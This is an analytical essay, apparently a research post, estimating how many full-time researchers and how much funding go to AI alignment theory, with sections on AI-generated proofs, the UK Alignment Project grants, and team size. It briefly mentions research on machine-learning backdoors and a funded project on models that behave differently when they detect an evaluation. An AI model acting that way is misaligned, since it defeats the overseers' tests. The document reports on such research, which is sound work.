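Some authors in the review may not have been working on alignment. Arb lists two papers by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her coauthors under corrigibility, but doesn't include her among the people it names for that agenda. One of the papers is about removing backdoors from machine-learning models without detecting them first. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that changes a model's behaviour when it receives a particular input.

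If a complexity theorist proves a theorem for its own sake and it later turns out to help with alignment, the time spent proving it should not be counted, however useful the theorem is. In 80,000 Hours' scheme, the theorem should instead affect the estimates of how much of the problem remains to be solved and how much new effort would achieve. If the theorist then spends three months working out what the result means for AI debate, those months add a quarter of an FTE.

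Goldwasser's own aims were easier to judge by 2026, when she was a researcher at RESI. Arb's search terms can also miss a relevant paper by an unknown theorist who never uses the word "alignment".

A doctoral student who spends a quarter of normal working hours on alignment theory for a year adds 0.25 full-time equivalents (FTE), and one who does so for nine months adds about 0.19. Time in lectures does not count as research, but the OECD acknowledges that the border between research and training is hard to identify for doctoral students.

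Under the OECD's rules, whether a student is counted also depends on pay. Statisticians should include doctoral students who receive a salary or grant for their research, and may include unfunded ones who contribute to the university's own projects. Master's students count only if they receive pay for research or if their research time is substantial and separable from their courses. These conditions make sense for a national survey that has to produce comparable figures from thousands of universities. In a field with a few dozen people, asking the students how many hours they worked is easier.

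Unpaid work needs a similar adjustment. Someone with an ordinary job who does mathematics for six hours a week, 46 weeks a year, works 276 hours, or about 0.15 FTE. That is above the level the OECD uses to check whether a contribution matters. But the OECD counts volunteers only if they contribute to an institution's own research, have skills comparable to its employees', follow a systematic plan, and are essential to the project. These conditions would exclude someone who posts proofs on a forum, though a participant in a well-run volunteer programme might qualify.

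When estimating how neglected alignment theory is, there is no reason to value a proof less because its author was unpaid. A count of researcher-hours should include unpaid time but report it separately, since it is missing from funding records and may stop when the researcher gets busy.

### Theorems from AI systems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and, on average, used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. People edited the write-up of one result about the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read.

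OpenAI claims that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. If OpenAI is right, a person spent minutes on the search for a typical proof, and a count of researcher-hours would be close to zero.

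The manuscripts cover mathematics in general, including theoretical computer science, which alignment theorists borrow from. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in complexity theory, but mathematicians have not confirmed the proof. If a result like this helped someone analyse AI debate, alignment theory would gain from work that took hardly any human time.

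We could try to convert the model's work into FTEs. Three hours for each of the 372 groups comes to 1,116 hours, or 0.6 FTE. If we also count the problems the model failed to solve, as we would for a human researcher, and assume that the failures took as long as the successes, the total is 12,000 hours, or nearly 7 FTEs. But an hour of thinking by a model isn't equivalent to an hour by a mathematician. If a mathematician would have needed a year for each group, the 372 groups come to 372 FTEs, about 600 times the first figure.

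*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) proposes a way to convert tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce, into researcher-days. It divides the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number a model uses on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, a proof that took a million tokens would be worth 2 researcher-days, but the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 0.2 to 20. The method is meant for AI systems at the level of human experts, and an open problem in mathematics is very different from a one-day task whose length is known in advance.

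People still have to check and understand the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Checking all 722 manuscripts at one working week each would take about 16 FTEs, more than the theory organizations on McAleese's list have in total.

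Even a proof that passes Lean may resolve few questions about alignment. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people have to judge whether the assumptions describe real AI systems. Much of alignment theory consists of such judgements. Agent foundations researchers, for example, often spend their time looking for the right definitions before there is anything to prove. Researcher-hours may therefore remain a better measure of conceptual work than of work on proofs.

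People and AI systems will often share the work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions six papers that mathematicians wrote with help from Meta's Muse Spark, using an ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a plan to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. If AI raises every theorist's productivity by the same factor, theory's neglectedness, as 80,000 Hours defines it, does not change, because one more theorist with the same tools still adds 1/R of the existing effort, although each hour now produces more.

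The proportion a newcomer adds falls if someone runs AI systems on alignment theory with few people involved. If there are R human theorists, the systems do the work of A more, and the newcomer does the work of one, the newcomer adds 1/(R + A). With 40 human theorists and no such systems, that is 2.5%. With systems that do the work of another 160, it is 0.5%, and counting only people would make theory look five times as neglected as it is. Google DeepMind already has a team for automated alignment research, according to Arb's review, so A may be above zero.

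For now, it would be better to publish human FTEs and AI computing side by side than to add them up, since the conversions between them differ by factors of hundreds. Outsiders would need developers to disclose how much computing they devote to alignment theory, including failed attempts. OpenAI gave an average for its mathematical results but, according to Engadget, did not release the computing time for individual problems.

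## Following the funding

Funders disclose more about their grants than AI developers do about their computing. Most grant records give a recipient, a date and an amount, so they can reveal theorists who are missing from every list of organizations. But they seldom show how many hours a grant paid for, and the same money can appear in several records.

### How to trace a grant

A funder may announce a sum long before it chooses recipients, and then pay each of them over several years. Resolution's spending on theorists' salaries since July is presumably a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment.

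If funders publish only the total and length of each award, we can estimate yearly funding by dividing the total by the number of years. A three-year grant of $300,000 then counts as $100,000 a year. A database that records the whole sum in the month of the award would show $300,000 in the first year and nothing in the next two, although the theorist did the same amount of work each year.

Universities also add overheads to a project's direct costs to pay for offices and administration. If a postdoctoral researcher costs £80,000 a year and the university adds 50%, a grant of £240,000 pays for two years of work instead of three.

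The hardest part is deciding which grants paid for theory. This requires a description of each project, because the same programme or recipient can cover both theory and other work. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme paid for Dovetail's mathematicians, but the University of Oxford (2025) describes a project in the same programme that is not alignment theory. It aims to give operators of Britain's power grid enough confidence to use multi-agent reinforcement learning. Similarly, a grant to Lightcone might support John Wentworth's research, since Lightcone is his fiscal sponsor, or it might support a website.

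### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a good test of this method because it invited theorists to apply without requiring them to found an organization. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. Besides the grants, the UK government offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post for the AI safety community, the institute said it had deliberately chosen research areas it thought the community underrated.

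Many of those areas were theoretical. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute that helped fund the programme, listed 11 areas in its call for proposals. Five are theoretical by name: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. A sixth combines evaluation with guarantees for reinforcement learning. The other five are cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks, methods for post-training and for drawing out a model's capabilities, and empirical work on overseeing and attacking AI systems. In one game theory problem, the AI Security Institute suggests modelling alignment as a game between a person and an AI system whose capabilities the person may not anticipate.

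Two of the programme's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it on the AI Security Institute's website for seeking provable guarantees. But theorists didn't necessarily receive most of the money. The institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

The programme's rules, set out in the same document, made it unlikely to create many organizations. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, research body, charity or company for the whole project. Independent researchers could apply, but the institute would usually pair them with an organization to receive and manage the grant. Funders would normally pay monthly in arrears, which is easier for a university than for a new charity with no reserves. They would pay the host organization, which would pay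 any collaborators elsewhere. If a researcher moved to another university, the agreement would end.

Companies could sell shares to investors instead of receiving grants. An investor who hopes to get the money back is not funding research in the same sense as a donor, so it would be better to report this money separately.

#### From £15 million to £27 million

The first awards came in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The UK government reported in its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the 60 projects came from eight countries.

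On the same day, the programme grew by £12 million to £27 million, with £5.6 million of the total coming from OpenAI. (OpenAI gave a higher figure for the programme, £30 million.) The institute described the £27 million as "available", and the government wrote that it "will now be made available", but neither said that the 60 projects would receive all of it. Applicants had drawn up their budgets the previous autumn, when the programme had £15 million to distribute, and both announcements promised a second round that summer. Readers could reasonably have supposed that the first round had used about £15 million and that the rest was for the second.

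The second round did not open. By August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute now claimed to have awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. This may be true if it gave the new money to projects already chosen and to a few more, or it may be a loose restatement of the February figure. The average grant would be £450,000 if 60 projects shared £27 million, or £250,000 if they shared £15 million, both well within the permitted range.

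The amount paid so far is smaller. The institute recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months. A two-year project that began in March 2026 would have received at most seven of its 24 monthly payments by the start of October. If all £27 million went to projects like this, the funders would have paid about £8 million by then. Shorter projects would have received a larger share of their money, and some would have finished.

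No similar programme is likely this year, so the institute's £27 million in alignment grants is better treated as two years' spending, or £13.5 million a year, than as an annual figure. After that, spending could fall to nothing.

#### What the grants pay for

Public descriptions of nine grants give a rough idea of how much went to theory:

| Subject | Host | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Yale, MIT and others | Theory |
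| Making the results of training predictable | Stanford | Theory and experiments |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Mostly engineering |
| Models that can tell when they face a test | ELLIS Institute in Tübingen | Experiments |
| Alignment midtraining | Unclear | Experiments |
| Four Canadian projects | Amii (2) and others | Unclear |

The first is the most clearly theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris want to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design". Unlike people, AI systems can be built to forget particular things, which may give designers new ways to shape the systems' behaviour.

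Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford is harder to classify, because the idea comes from theory but much of the money presumably goes to experiments. Today's optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays to test the method at a meaningful scale, including whether it can steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

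LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The ELLIS Institute project studies models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and is meant to produce datasets, measurement tools and code. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments on alignment during a stage of training before the final adjustments, and acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project. The Canadian projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each of those subjects can involve theorems, experiments or both.

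If we exclude the four Canadian projects and count the Stanford one as half theoretical, theory accounts for 1.5 of the remaining five, or 30%. Its share of all nine is 61% if all the Canadian projects are theoretical and 17% if none are. The nine are not a random sample of the 60, because the institute chose three of them to illustrate the programme's range. This count also gives a £50,000 project the same weight as a £1 million one. Classifying the full list of awardees could change the estimate considerably. For now, 30% seems a better guess than 45%, the share of research areas with a theoretical name.

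LawZero is the only host in the table that would clearly count as a new AI safety organization from 2023–2025, and its project is not mainly theoretical. Economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford stayed in their existing posts. Two of the ELLIS project's three leaders, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko, joined the institute in autumn 2025, and each leads a new research group there. These groups could add two organizations to a list like McAleese's, but none to a list of legal entities.

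### From pounds to person-years

We can convert a grant programme into labour with three numbers:

person-years of theory = (money awarded × theory's share) ÷ cost of one person-year

Suppose that a person-year costs £120,000, including overheads, and that the work lasts two years. The table gives the number of FTEs this would pay for during those two years:

| Theory's share of the money | If the funders awarded £15 million | If they awarded £27 million |
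|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 23 |
| 30% | 19 | 34 |
| 45% | 28 | 51 |

A 30% share of the £27 million would give theory £8.1 million, enough for about 68 person-years, or 34 FTEs for two years. Even the lowest figure in the table is slightly higher than the 12 FTEs that McAleese estimated for all active theory organizations.

We can check the assumed cost against the ELLIS grant, which fully supports five researchers for two years, or 10 person-years. The institute's grants went up to £1 million, so each person-year at ELLIS cost at most £100,000. At that price, every figure in the table would rise by a fifth. However, the £27 million may include the £5 million in computing credits, which cannot pay salaries. Leaving out the credits would reduce the figures in the right-hand column by almost a fifth, so the two corrections would nearly cancel.

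Some of this work would have happened without the grants. The institute let universities charge for professors' time as well as for new postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and stated no preference between them. Paying for a year of a new postdoctoral researcher who would otherwise have worked on something else adds a whole person-year to alignment theory, but reimbursing a university for a professor already working on the same problem adds little. If half the money went to people who would have done the work anyway, the increase would be 17 FTEs instead of 34.

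If none of the 34 were already working on alignment theory, adding them to the 21 to 41 FTEs estimated from the names in Arb's review for 2025 would bring the total to 55 to 75 FTEs. On 80,000 Hours' scale, theory's neglectedness would fall by another 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The grants could also raise theory's share of FTEs. At the same cost per person, the remaining 70% of the £27 million would pay for 79 FTEs of other work. Adding these and the grant-funded theory FTEs to McAleese's list would raise theory from 12 of 604 FTEs to 46 of 717, or 6%. This matches theory's share of the active organizations on the list, so counting organizations would no longer overstate theory's share of FTEs. But this calculation ignores other work outside the listed organizations. Also, if theory received only 20% of the grants, it would still have less than 5% of the FTEs.

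The Alignment Project launched in 2025, but the institute did not expect to choose the recipients until that November, and it announced them in 2026. Hardly any of the funded work can have taken place in 2023–2025, so it does not refute a claim made in 2025 that theory received little investment. The project's announcement in July 2025 was, however, a reason to expect more investment.

### Other funders

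Coefficient Giving used to give less in this area than its reputation suggests. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. (The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving was also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) The Alignment Project's initial £15 million, about $20 million, was therefore more than Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given such projects that year, though the British money was for work that could last two years.

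The $12 million total covers both experiments and theory, without showing how much went to each. Theory would have received $240,000 if its share of the money had matched its 2% share of the FTEs on McAleese's list. The single grant to the University of Texas the following May was $1.65 million, about seven times as much. At $160,000 a person-year, close to the cost assumed for the Alignment Project, the Texas grant would pay for about 10 person-years, as many as the ELLIS grant.

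Manifund, a website through which individual experts give away money from budgets assigned to them, has more detailed records. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant these experts, called regrantors, have made. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Judging by titles and short descriptions, three projects were theoretical:

- $80,000 for work on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate still take each other's likely decisions into account
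- $40,000 for a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models"
- $10,000 for one called "Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics"

Together they received $130,000, or 6.5% of the money. The acausal project accounts for four of the six grants because three regrantors supported it, one of them twice. Counting grants instead of projects would therefore double the apparent number of theory projects.

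Classification matters even more than counting. The largest recipient was Forethought, which received $365,000 for research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 of this, described its work as "high-level strategic thinking". This research is conceptual, but most of it probably concerns what society should do about powerful AI rather than how to make AI systems do what people intend. Classifying Forethought's work as theory would raise theory's share to 25%.

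The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations also include money for theory. The six listed earlier total $1,667,000. More than three quarters of this was for Sam Eisenstat, Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, and the rest was for AFFINE and CORAL. The next table sorts these known theory grants by who would do the work, ignoring fiscal sponsors. A dash means the records discussed here contain no clear example, not that none exist.

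| Funder | Individuals and informal teams | Universities | Organizations and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $1,283,000 | – | $384,000 |
| Manifund, April 2025 to June 2026 | $130,000 | – | $25,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, May 2025 | – | $1,650,000 | – |
| Coefficient Giving, July 2026 | – | – | $160 million committed |

The $25,000 in the second row is for PIBBSS, which also supports basic research other than theory. The table is also far from complete, omitting, for example, ARC's income, which would add to the last column, and ARIA's grant to Dovetail. At Dovetail's rate of £36,000 a year, four to six full-time researchers would cost £144,000 to £216,000 a year in stipends.

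Excluding Resolution, the grants in the table total about $3.5 million, of which only 12% went to organizations or small groups. The Long-Term Future Fund's earlier grants to theorists also went mostly to individuals. This supports the claim that counting organizations misses much of the investment in theory. But the sums are small. At $160,000 a person-year, $3.5 million would pay for about 22 person-years, and some of the grants last more than one year.

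The commitment to Resolution is much larger, with a base of $108 million, nine times what Coefficient Giving gave all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Even if a person-year at Resolution costs $400,000, to allow for high salaries and computing, the base would pay for 270 person-years, about four times as many as the Alignment Project might fund for theorists. Some of that work will be experimental, but the whole commitment would add only one organization to a list for 2026 and none to a list for 2023–2025.

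### Money that appears twice

Adding up every funder's total overstates what researchers receive if the funders also give money to each other. OpenAI can report the £5.6 million it gave the Alignment Project as its own spending on alignment, and UK AISI includes the same sum in its £27 million. Someone who added the two would get £32.6 million. The correct total is

money for researchers = all payments − payments from one funder on the list to another

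Resolution's plan to regrant part of its base could produce longer chains of payments. Suppose it gives $100,000 to an independent theorist who has a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient Giving pays Resolution, Resolution pays the sponsor, and the sponsor pays the theorist. Adding up the payments gives $300,000, although the theorist receives only $100,000, less any fee. It is safest to count only the last payment before someone does the research. This also accounts for delays when a funder receives money in one year and passes it on in the next.

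The Canadian grants show how one award can appear in several records. Brooks announced that CIFAR was committing $1 million to the initiative and that each of four projects would receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, announced the two grants that went to its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. UK AISI names CIFAR as a backer of the programme that includes these projects, so its total may also include the grants. A researcher compiling a database from press releases could easily enter Kong's grant three times.

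The headline figure of $1 million also does not match the awards. Four grants of $165,000 come to $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two. The $1 million might include computing, or be based on only some projects getting a second year. $660,000 is the better estimate of funding in 2026.

Two funders can also pay for the same project without any money passing between them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* received grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Adding the two grants is correct because both funders paid, but a count of researchers based on each funder's records would include the team twice. The Alignment Project allowed such co-funding as long as applicants declared it, so its files may contain the information needed to correct the double counting.

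### Work that grants do not show

Even a perfect record of grants would miss much of the field. A professor with a permanent post can spend a quarter of the year on alignment theory without applying for a grant. The university pays for that time through the professor's salary, and nobody announces it as alignment funding. The professor may also hold a grant for work on complexity theory, such as one from the US National Science Foundation. A search for "alignment" wouldn't find that grant, and most of the money might go to unrelated theorems.

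Funding for doctoral students creates a similar problem. The Alignment Project could pay for a student's time on a project but was not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. If a student continued the same research on a university stipend after the grant ended, the funding record would show a decline even though the work continued.

Staff at companies and government institutes are missing too. Google DeepMind's accounts don't show what it spends on theorists, and UK AISI pays its own researchers separately from the grants. These researchers also help the grantees, typically with a monthly call. If each call lasts an hour, 60 projects would take up 720 hours a year, or 0.4 FTE, not counting time spent reading drafts or checking proofs.

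Finally, theory often costs less than experimental work, so its share of the money can be much lower than its share of the work. Suppose a theorist costs £80,000 a year and an experimenter £160,000, including computing. A programme that spends 30% of every £1 million on theory and the rest on experiments could then fund 3.75 theorists and about 4.4 experimenters, so 46% of its researchers would be theorists. At £80,000 a year per theorist, the Alignment Project's estimated £8.1 million for theory would support 51 FTEs for two years instead of 34.

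At Dovetail's rate of £36,000, it would support more than 110. But many of Dovetail's members are early in their careers. Few economics professors would accept that rate, and a beginner's proof may not be a good substitute for an expert's.

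## What a shortage of new organizations still shows

Beginners become experts by staying in a field for years and learning from people who already know it, and organizations are good at making both possible. So someone could accept that a list of organizations misses many theorists and still worry that so few of the new organizations work on theory.

### What an organization adds

A board member of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), then a fairly new nonprofit, once described two kinds of research agenda in the field. Large groups pursued a few agendas, mostly interpretability and training on human feedback. The rest formed a long tail, each pursued by one to three people. The board member believed that many ideas in the tail could grow but lacked institutional support. FAR therefore set out to hire engineers, junior scientists and writers to help outside researchers with their agendas,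 and to invest more in the agendas that worked.

The description fits theory well, since Arb's review lists only one person under some theoretical agendas. But FAR's examples were experimental, such as attacks on superhuman game-playing systems. An engineer can help an experimenter run twice as many experiments, but can do little for someone looking for the right definition of an agent. A second theorist would help that person more. FAR also planned for one organization to serve many agendas, so all the small agendas could have received help while the number of organizations rose by only one.

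*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Reinhardt, 2022) makes a similar case for American science in general. Federal agencies mostly pay for projects with fixed milestones, so researchers have to follow the plan in their application even after they have learned enough to make a better one. Reinhardt wants whoever designs the research to control the money. He proposed that the National Science Foundation spend $100 million a year for ten years on 5 to 15 independent research organizations that had already attracted donations. The foundation would spend up to another $100 million a year to support the best two indefinitely.

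Reinhardt's evidence consists mainly of a few successes, including the biology campus Janelia, the robotics company Willow Garage and early SpaceX. He concedes that many newer organizations are too young to have clear results. His examples also needed laboratories, robots or rockets, which theorists don't need. His main argument is about autonomy, and a theorist can have that without an organization. John Wentworth could change direction whenever he liked on his $50,000 grant for general research. But the grant lasted only six months, while Reinhardt's programme would last ten years.

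### Small teams and new ideas

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which used data on more than 50 million teams, reports that small teams tend to introduce new ideas while large ones develop existing ideas. Someone defending solitary theorists could cite this finding. If it is right, a field made up of tiny projects might be in good shape.

The finding depends on a measure called the disruption index. Some later papers cite a given paper but none of its references (F of them), some cite both the paper and at least one reference (B), and some cite only the references (R). The index is

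D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and no later paper cites any of its references.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute most of the small-team advantage to the formula. Large teams cite more references, and a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which increases B and R and lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, larger teams scored higher. When they scored about 47 million papers against one reference at a time, the average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

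A year earlier, Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original finding from earlier work by Wu and others. They adjusted for the number of references and still found that small teams were more disruptive, provided they counted citations for at least ten years. With a five-year window, large teams were more disruptive. They attribute this difference to other researchers taking longer to notice work by small teams. But in Huang and Xie's data, once the reference lists were equal, large teams were more disruptive in every window from 2 to 30 years.

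Huang and Xie also tested both measures on celebrated papers, such as those that won Nobel Prizes. Their measure ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index, depending on the prize. But a paper with 10,000 citations will score close to 1 against a reference with 100, however their ideas are related, so the new measure may partly reflect fame. Papers by larger teams also tend to get more citations. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

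It would be unwise to use this dispute to argue for or against small theory groups, because both sides count authors per paper, and a theorist who writes alone may work in a department of fifty.

### How large a theory group should be

In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) studied whole groups, using the British assessment data discussed earlier. They define critical mass as the size below which a group is vulnerable in the long run, and calculate it by asking where a new researcher would add most. If quality per head is a + bN in a group of N people, the group's total strength is aN + bN², and one more member adds about a + 2bN. This gain grows with N up to the breakpoint, the size at which quality per head levels off. A group below the breakpoint gains more from a new member than a group above it only if it has at least half as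 many people as the breakpoint, so they set the critical mass at half the breakpoint.

| Subject | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Economics | 5.3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 |
| Physics | 12.7 |

The four active theory organizations on McAleese's list have 5, 4, 2 and 1 FTEs. All four are below the critical mass for applied mathematics, but only the smallest might be below it for pure mathematics. Berche and colleagues add that good research is possible below the critical mass.

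On this model, merging the four organizations would help. If each FTE is one person, the four contain 17 possible pairs of colleagues. A single organization of 12 would contain 66, and would still be just below the breakpoint for applied mathematics. A list would show the merger as a loss of three organizations.

But good groups may attract more people. Kenna and Berche think this plays only a minor part, because if it were the main cause, quality would keep rising with size instead of levelling off. In *Productivity and mobility in academic research*, Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker (2013) used a better test. They followed 32,574 mathematicians from 1984 to 2006 and used moves between universities to separate the effect of a department from the talent of its members. Mathematicians in large departments published more, but mostly because those departments had hired better people. Once Dubois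 and colleagues adjusted for talent, the effect of size was negligible.

Research has found that mathematicians do better among colleagues with similar interests, which is perhaps the best evidence in favour of theory organizations. A professor of complexity theory may have fifty colleagues and nobody nearby who thinks about AI debate, whereas each member of a specialized group of five could have four colleagues who do. A team inside a larger institution could offer the same benefit.

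### Isolated and short-term researchers

An estimate of 21 to 41 FTEs for theory could still be misleading if many of the hours come from people who work alone or leave after a few months. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment theorists achieve per hour, so the evidence comes from other fields and from people who assess grants.

Working alone does not seem to be a handicap for mathematicians. Dubois and colleagues found that mathematicians with more coauthors had lower total output, although collaboration between different specialities raised it. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, which counts against collaboration. They also included only people with at least two articles in 98 leading journals, so anyone who worked alone and published nothing would not be in the data.

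Isolation may do more harm in agent foundations than in mathematics, because proving a theorem doesn't show that it matters for AI. A forum page called *Independent research* quotes Daniel Eth, who assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought the biggest danger for long-term independent researchers was losing touch with a field's actual concerns and producing almost nothing of value, but that the researcher he was assessing had avoided it. The fund also credited Wentworth's independent work with influencing leading safety researchers. Independent researchers also need not work in isolation. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* warns readers to expect to set their own research agenda, but notes that some self-employed researchers have mentors.

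Short stays are a clearer problem. If someone needs L months to learn the subject and stays for T months, the share of that time left for research is

1 − L/T

Alex Altair found that his fellows at Dovetail needed about three months before they could start research. At that rate, a three-month fellowship leaves no time for research, six months leaves half, and three years leaves 92%. Three months may be an underestimate. One agent foundations researcher wrote that whenever he tried to use work he thought he understood, he found he had not understood it deeply enough. Dubois and colleagues found that the output of mathematicians who stay active typically rises for about ten years and then stays almost constant for the rest of their careers.

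Continuity therefore matters a great deal, but a theorist can get it from a series of grants or a university post. An organization can fail to provide it, as happened with MIRI's theorists in 2024.

If an hour of work outside the theory organizations counts for half as much as an hour inside them, the total falls from 21–41 FTEs to roughly 16–27, which is still more than the 12 FTEs at theory organizations. That discount is probably too severe, because it also applies to theorists at UK AISI, who had colleagues and salaries. Counting organizations does not correct for differences in the value of an hour either.

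### New organizations as an early sign

Founders and funders have to agree to start an organization before it can hire anyone, so new organizations might show where a field is heading earlier than a headcount does. Resolution, for example, was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months of its launch. The new evaluations organizations of 2023–2025 also reflected a real shift of people and money.

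The absence of new organizations is a much weaker sign. In 2025, Coefficient Giving funded complexity theory at the University of Texas, ARIA paid for Dovetail's expansion, and UK AISI invited theorists to apply to the Alignment Project. Extrapolating from the number of new organizations would have suggested little investment in theory, because Orthogonal was still the only one with a theory label early that year. UK AISI's invitation appeared about seven months before the institute announced the grants, so it was a better early sign of investment than any list of organizations.

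When OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the project, it said that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing. It wanted to support independent and conceptual work that people can do elsewhere. A professor can do such work without founding an organization, so this kind of money can fund research without going to new organizations.

A new organization also needs someone who wants to run it. MIRI's former theorists had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda, and their attempt at an umbrella organization raised little money. Either problem could have kept them off a list of organizations, but only the poor fundraising is evidence of low investment.

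### What one more researcher is worth

Suppose that a recount finds more theorists than anyone expected. Theory may still have too few. A simple way to work this out is to assume that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of value:

V = k ln H

Here H is the number of FTEs, ln is the natural logarithm, and k stands for the importance and tractability of the problem. The slope of this curve is k/H. If H is twice as large as a donor thought, one more researcher is therefore worth about half as much. The exact gain from one more FTE is k ln(1 + 1/H), which gives the following values:

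| FTEs in theory | Source of the estimate | Value of one more, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Theory organizations on McAleese's list | 100% |
| 24 | Twice that number | 51% |
| 21 to 41 | People named in Arb's review | 58% to 30% |
| 55 to 75 | The same people plus the estimate for the Alignment Project | 23% to 17% |

A donor might think that theory has 12 FTEs and that one more theorist would do three times as much good as one more experimenter. If theory actually has 41 FTEs, the theorist would do only 0.9 times as much good, and the donor should pay for the experimenter. But if the donor originally thought the theorist would do ten times as much good, the corrected figure would still be three times, and theory would still be too small despite being more than three times as large as the donor thought.

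The same model suggests how to divide a fixed number of researchers among several subjects. Total value is highest when k/H is the same for each subject, because otherwise moving a researcher to a subject with a higher k/H would increase it. Each subject's share of the researchers should then equal its share of the combined k. If theory has 2% of technical researchers, as on McAleese's list, that share is right only if theory also has 2% of the combined importance and tractability. A donor who thinks theory has 20% of the combined importance and tractability should want far more theorists, even if the true share of researchers is 6%.

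Counting people cannot determine k, and a subject looks more neglected when people leave it because they found it intractable. But a recount can lower the estimate of tractability. If 40 people produced the results that donors had credited to 12, each person achieved less on average than the donors assumed, unless the recount also reveals results the donors had missed.

The logarithm is least reliable for very small fields. On a logarithmic scale, each new researcher adds less than the last, but in Kenna and Berche's model, each person who joins a group below its breakpoint adds more. Theory might also have little value until it is nearly complete. In *Agent foundations*, Altair hopes that the subject can one day have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had. If it needs anything like that many to succeed, the difference between 12 and 41 hardly matters.

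### Whether theory deserves more

Altair's case for more theorists relies on precedents. Cosmologists worked out a detailed theory of the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it. Nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right, and people invented general-purpose programming languages before building general-purpose computers. In a reply to a critic, one commenter added Einstein's thought experiments and information theory. The commenter also pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere, so theory's many failures are not a special reason to reject it.

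Other supporters argue that early theoretical work identified problems that experimenters now study in language models. They also doubt that more theory would mean fewer experiments, since many of the people who could do the mathematics are less suited to machine learning. Theoretical work also has the advantage of low cost.

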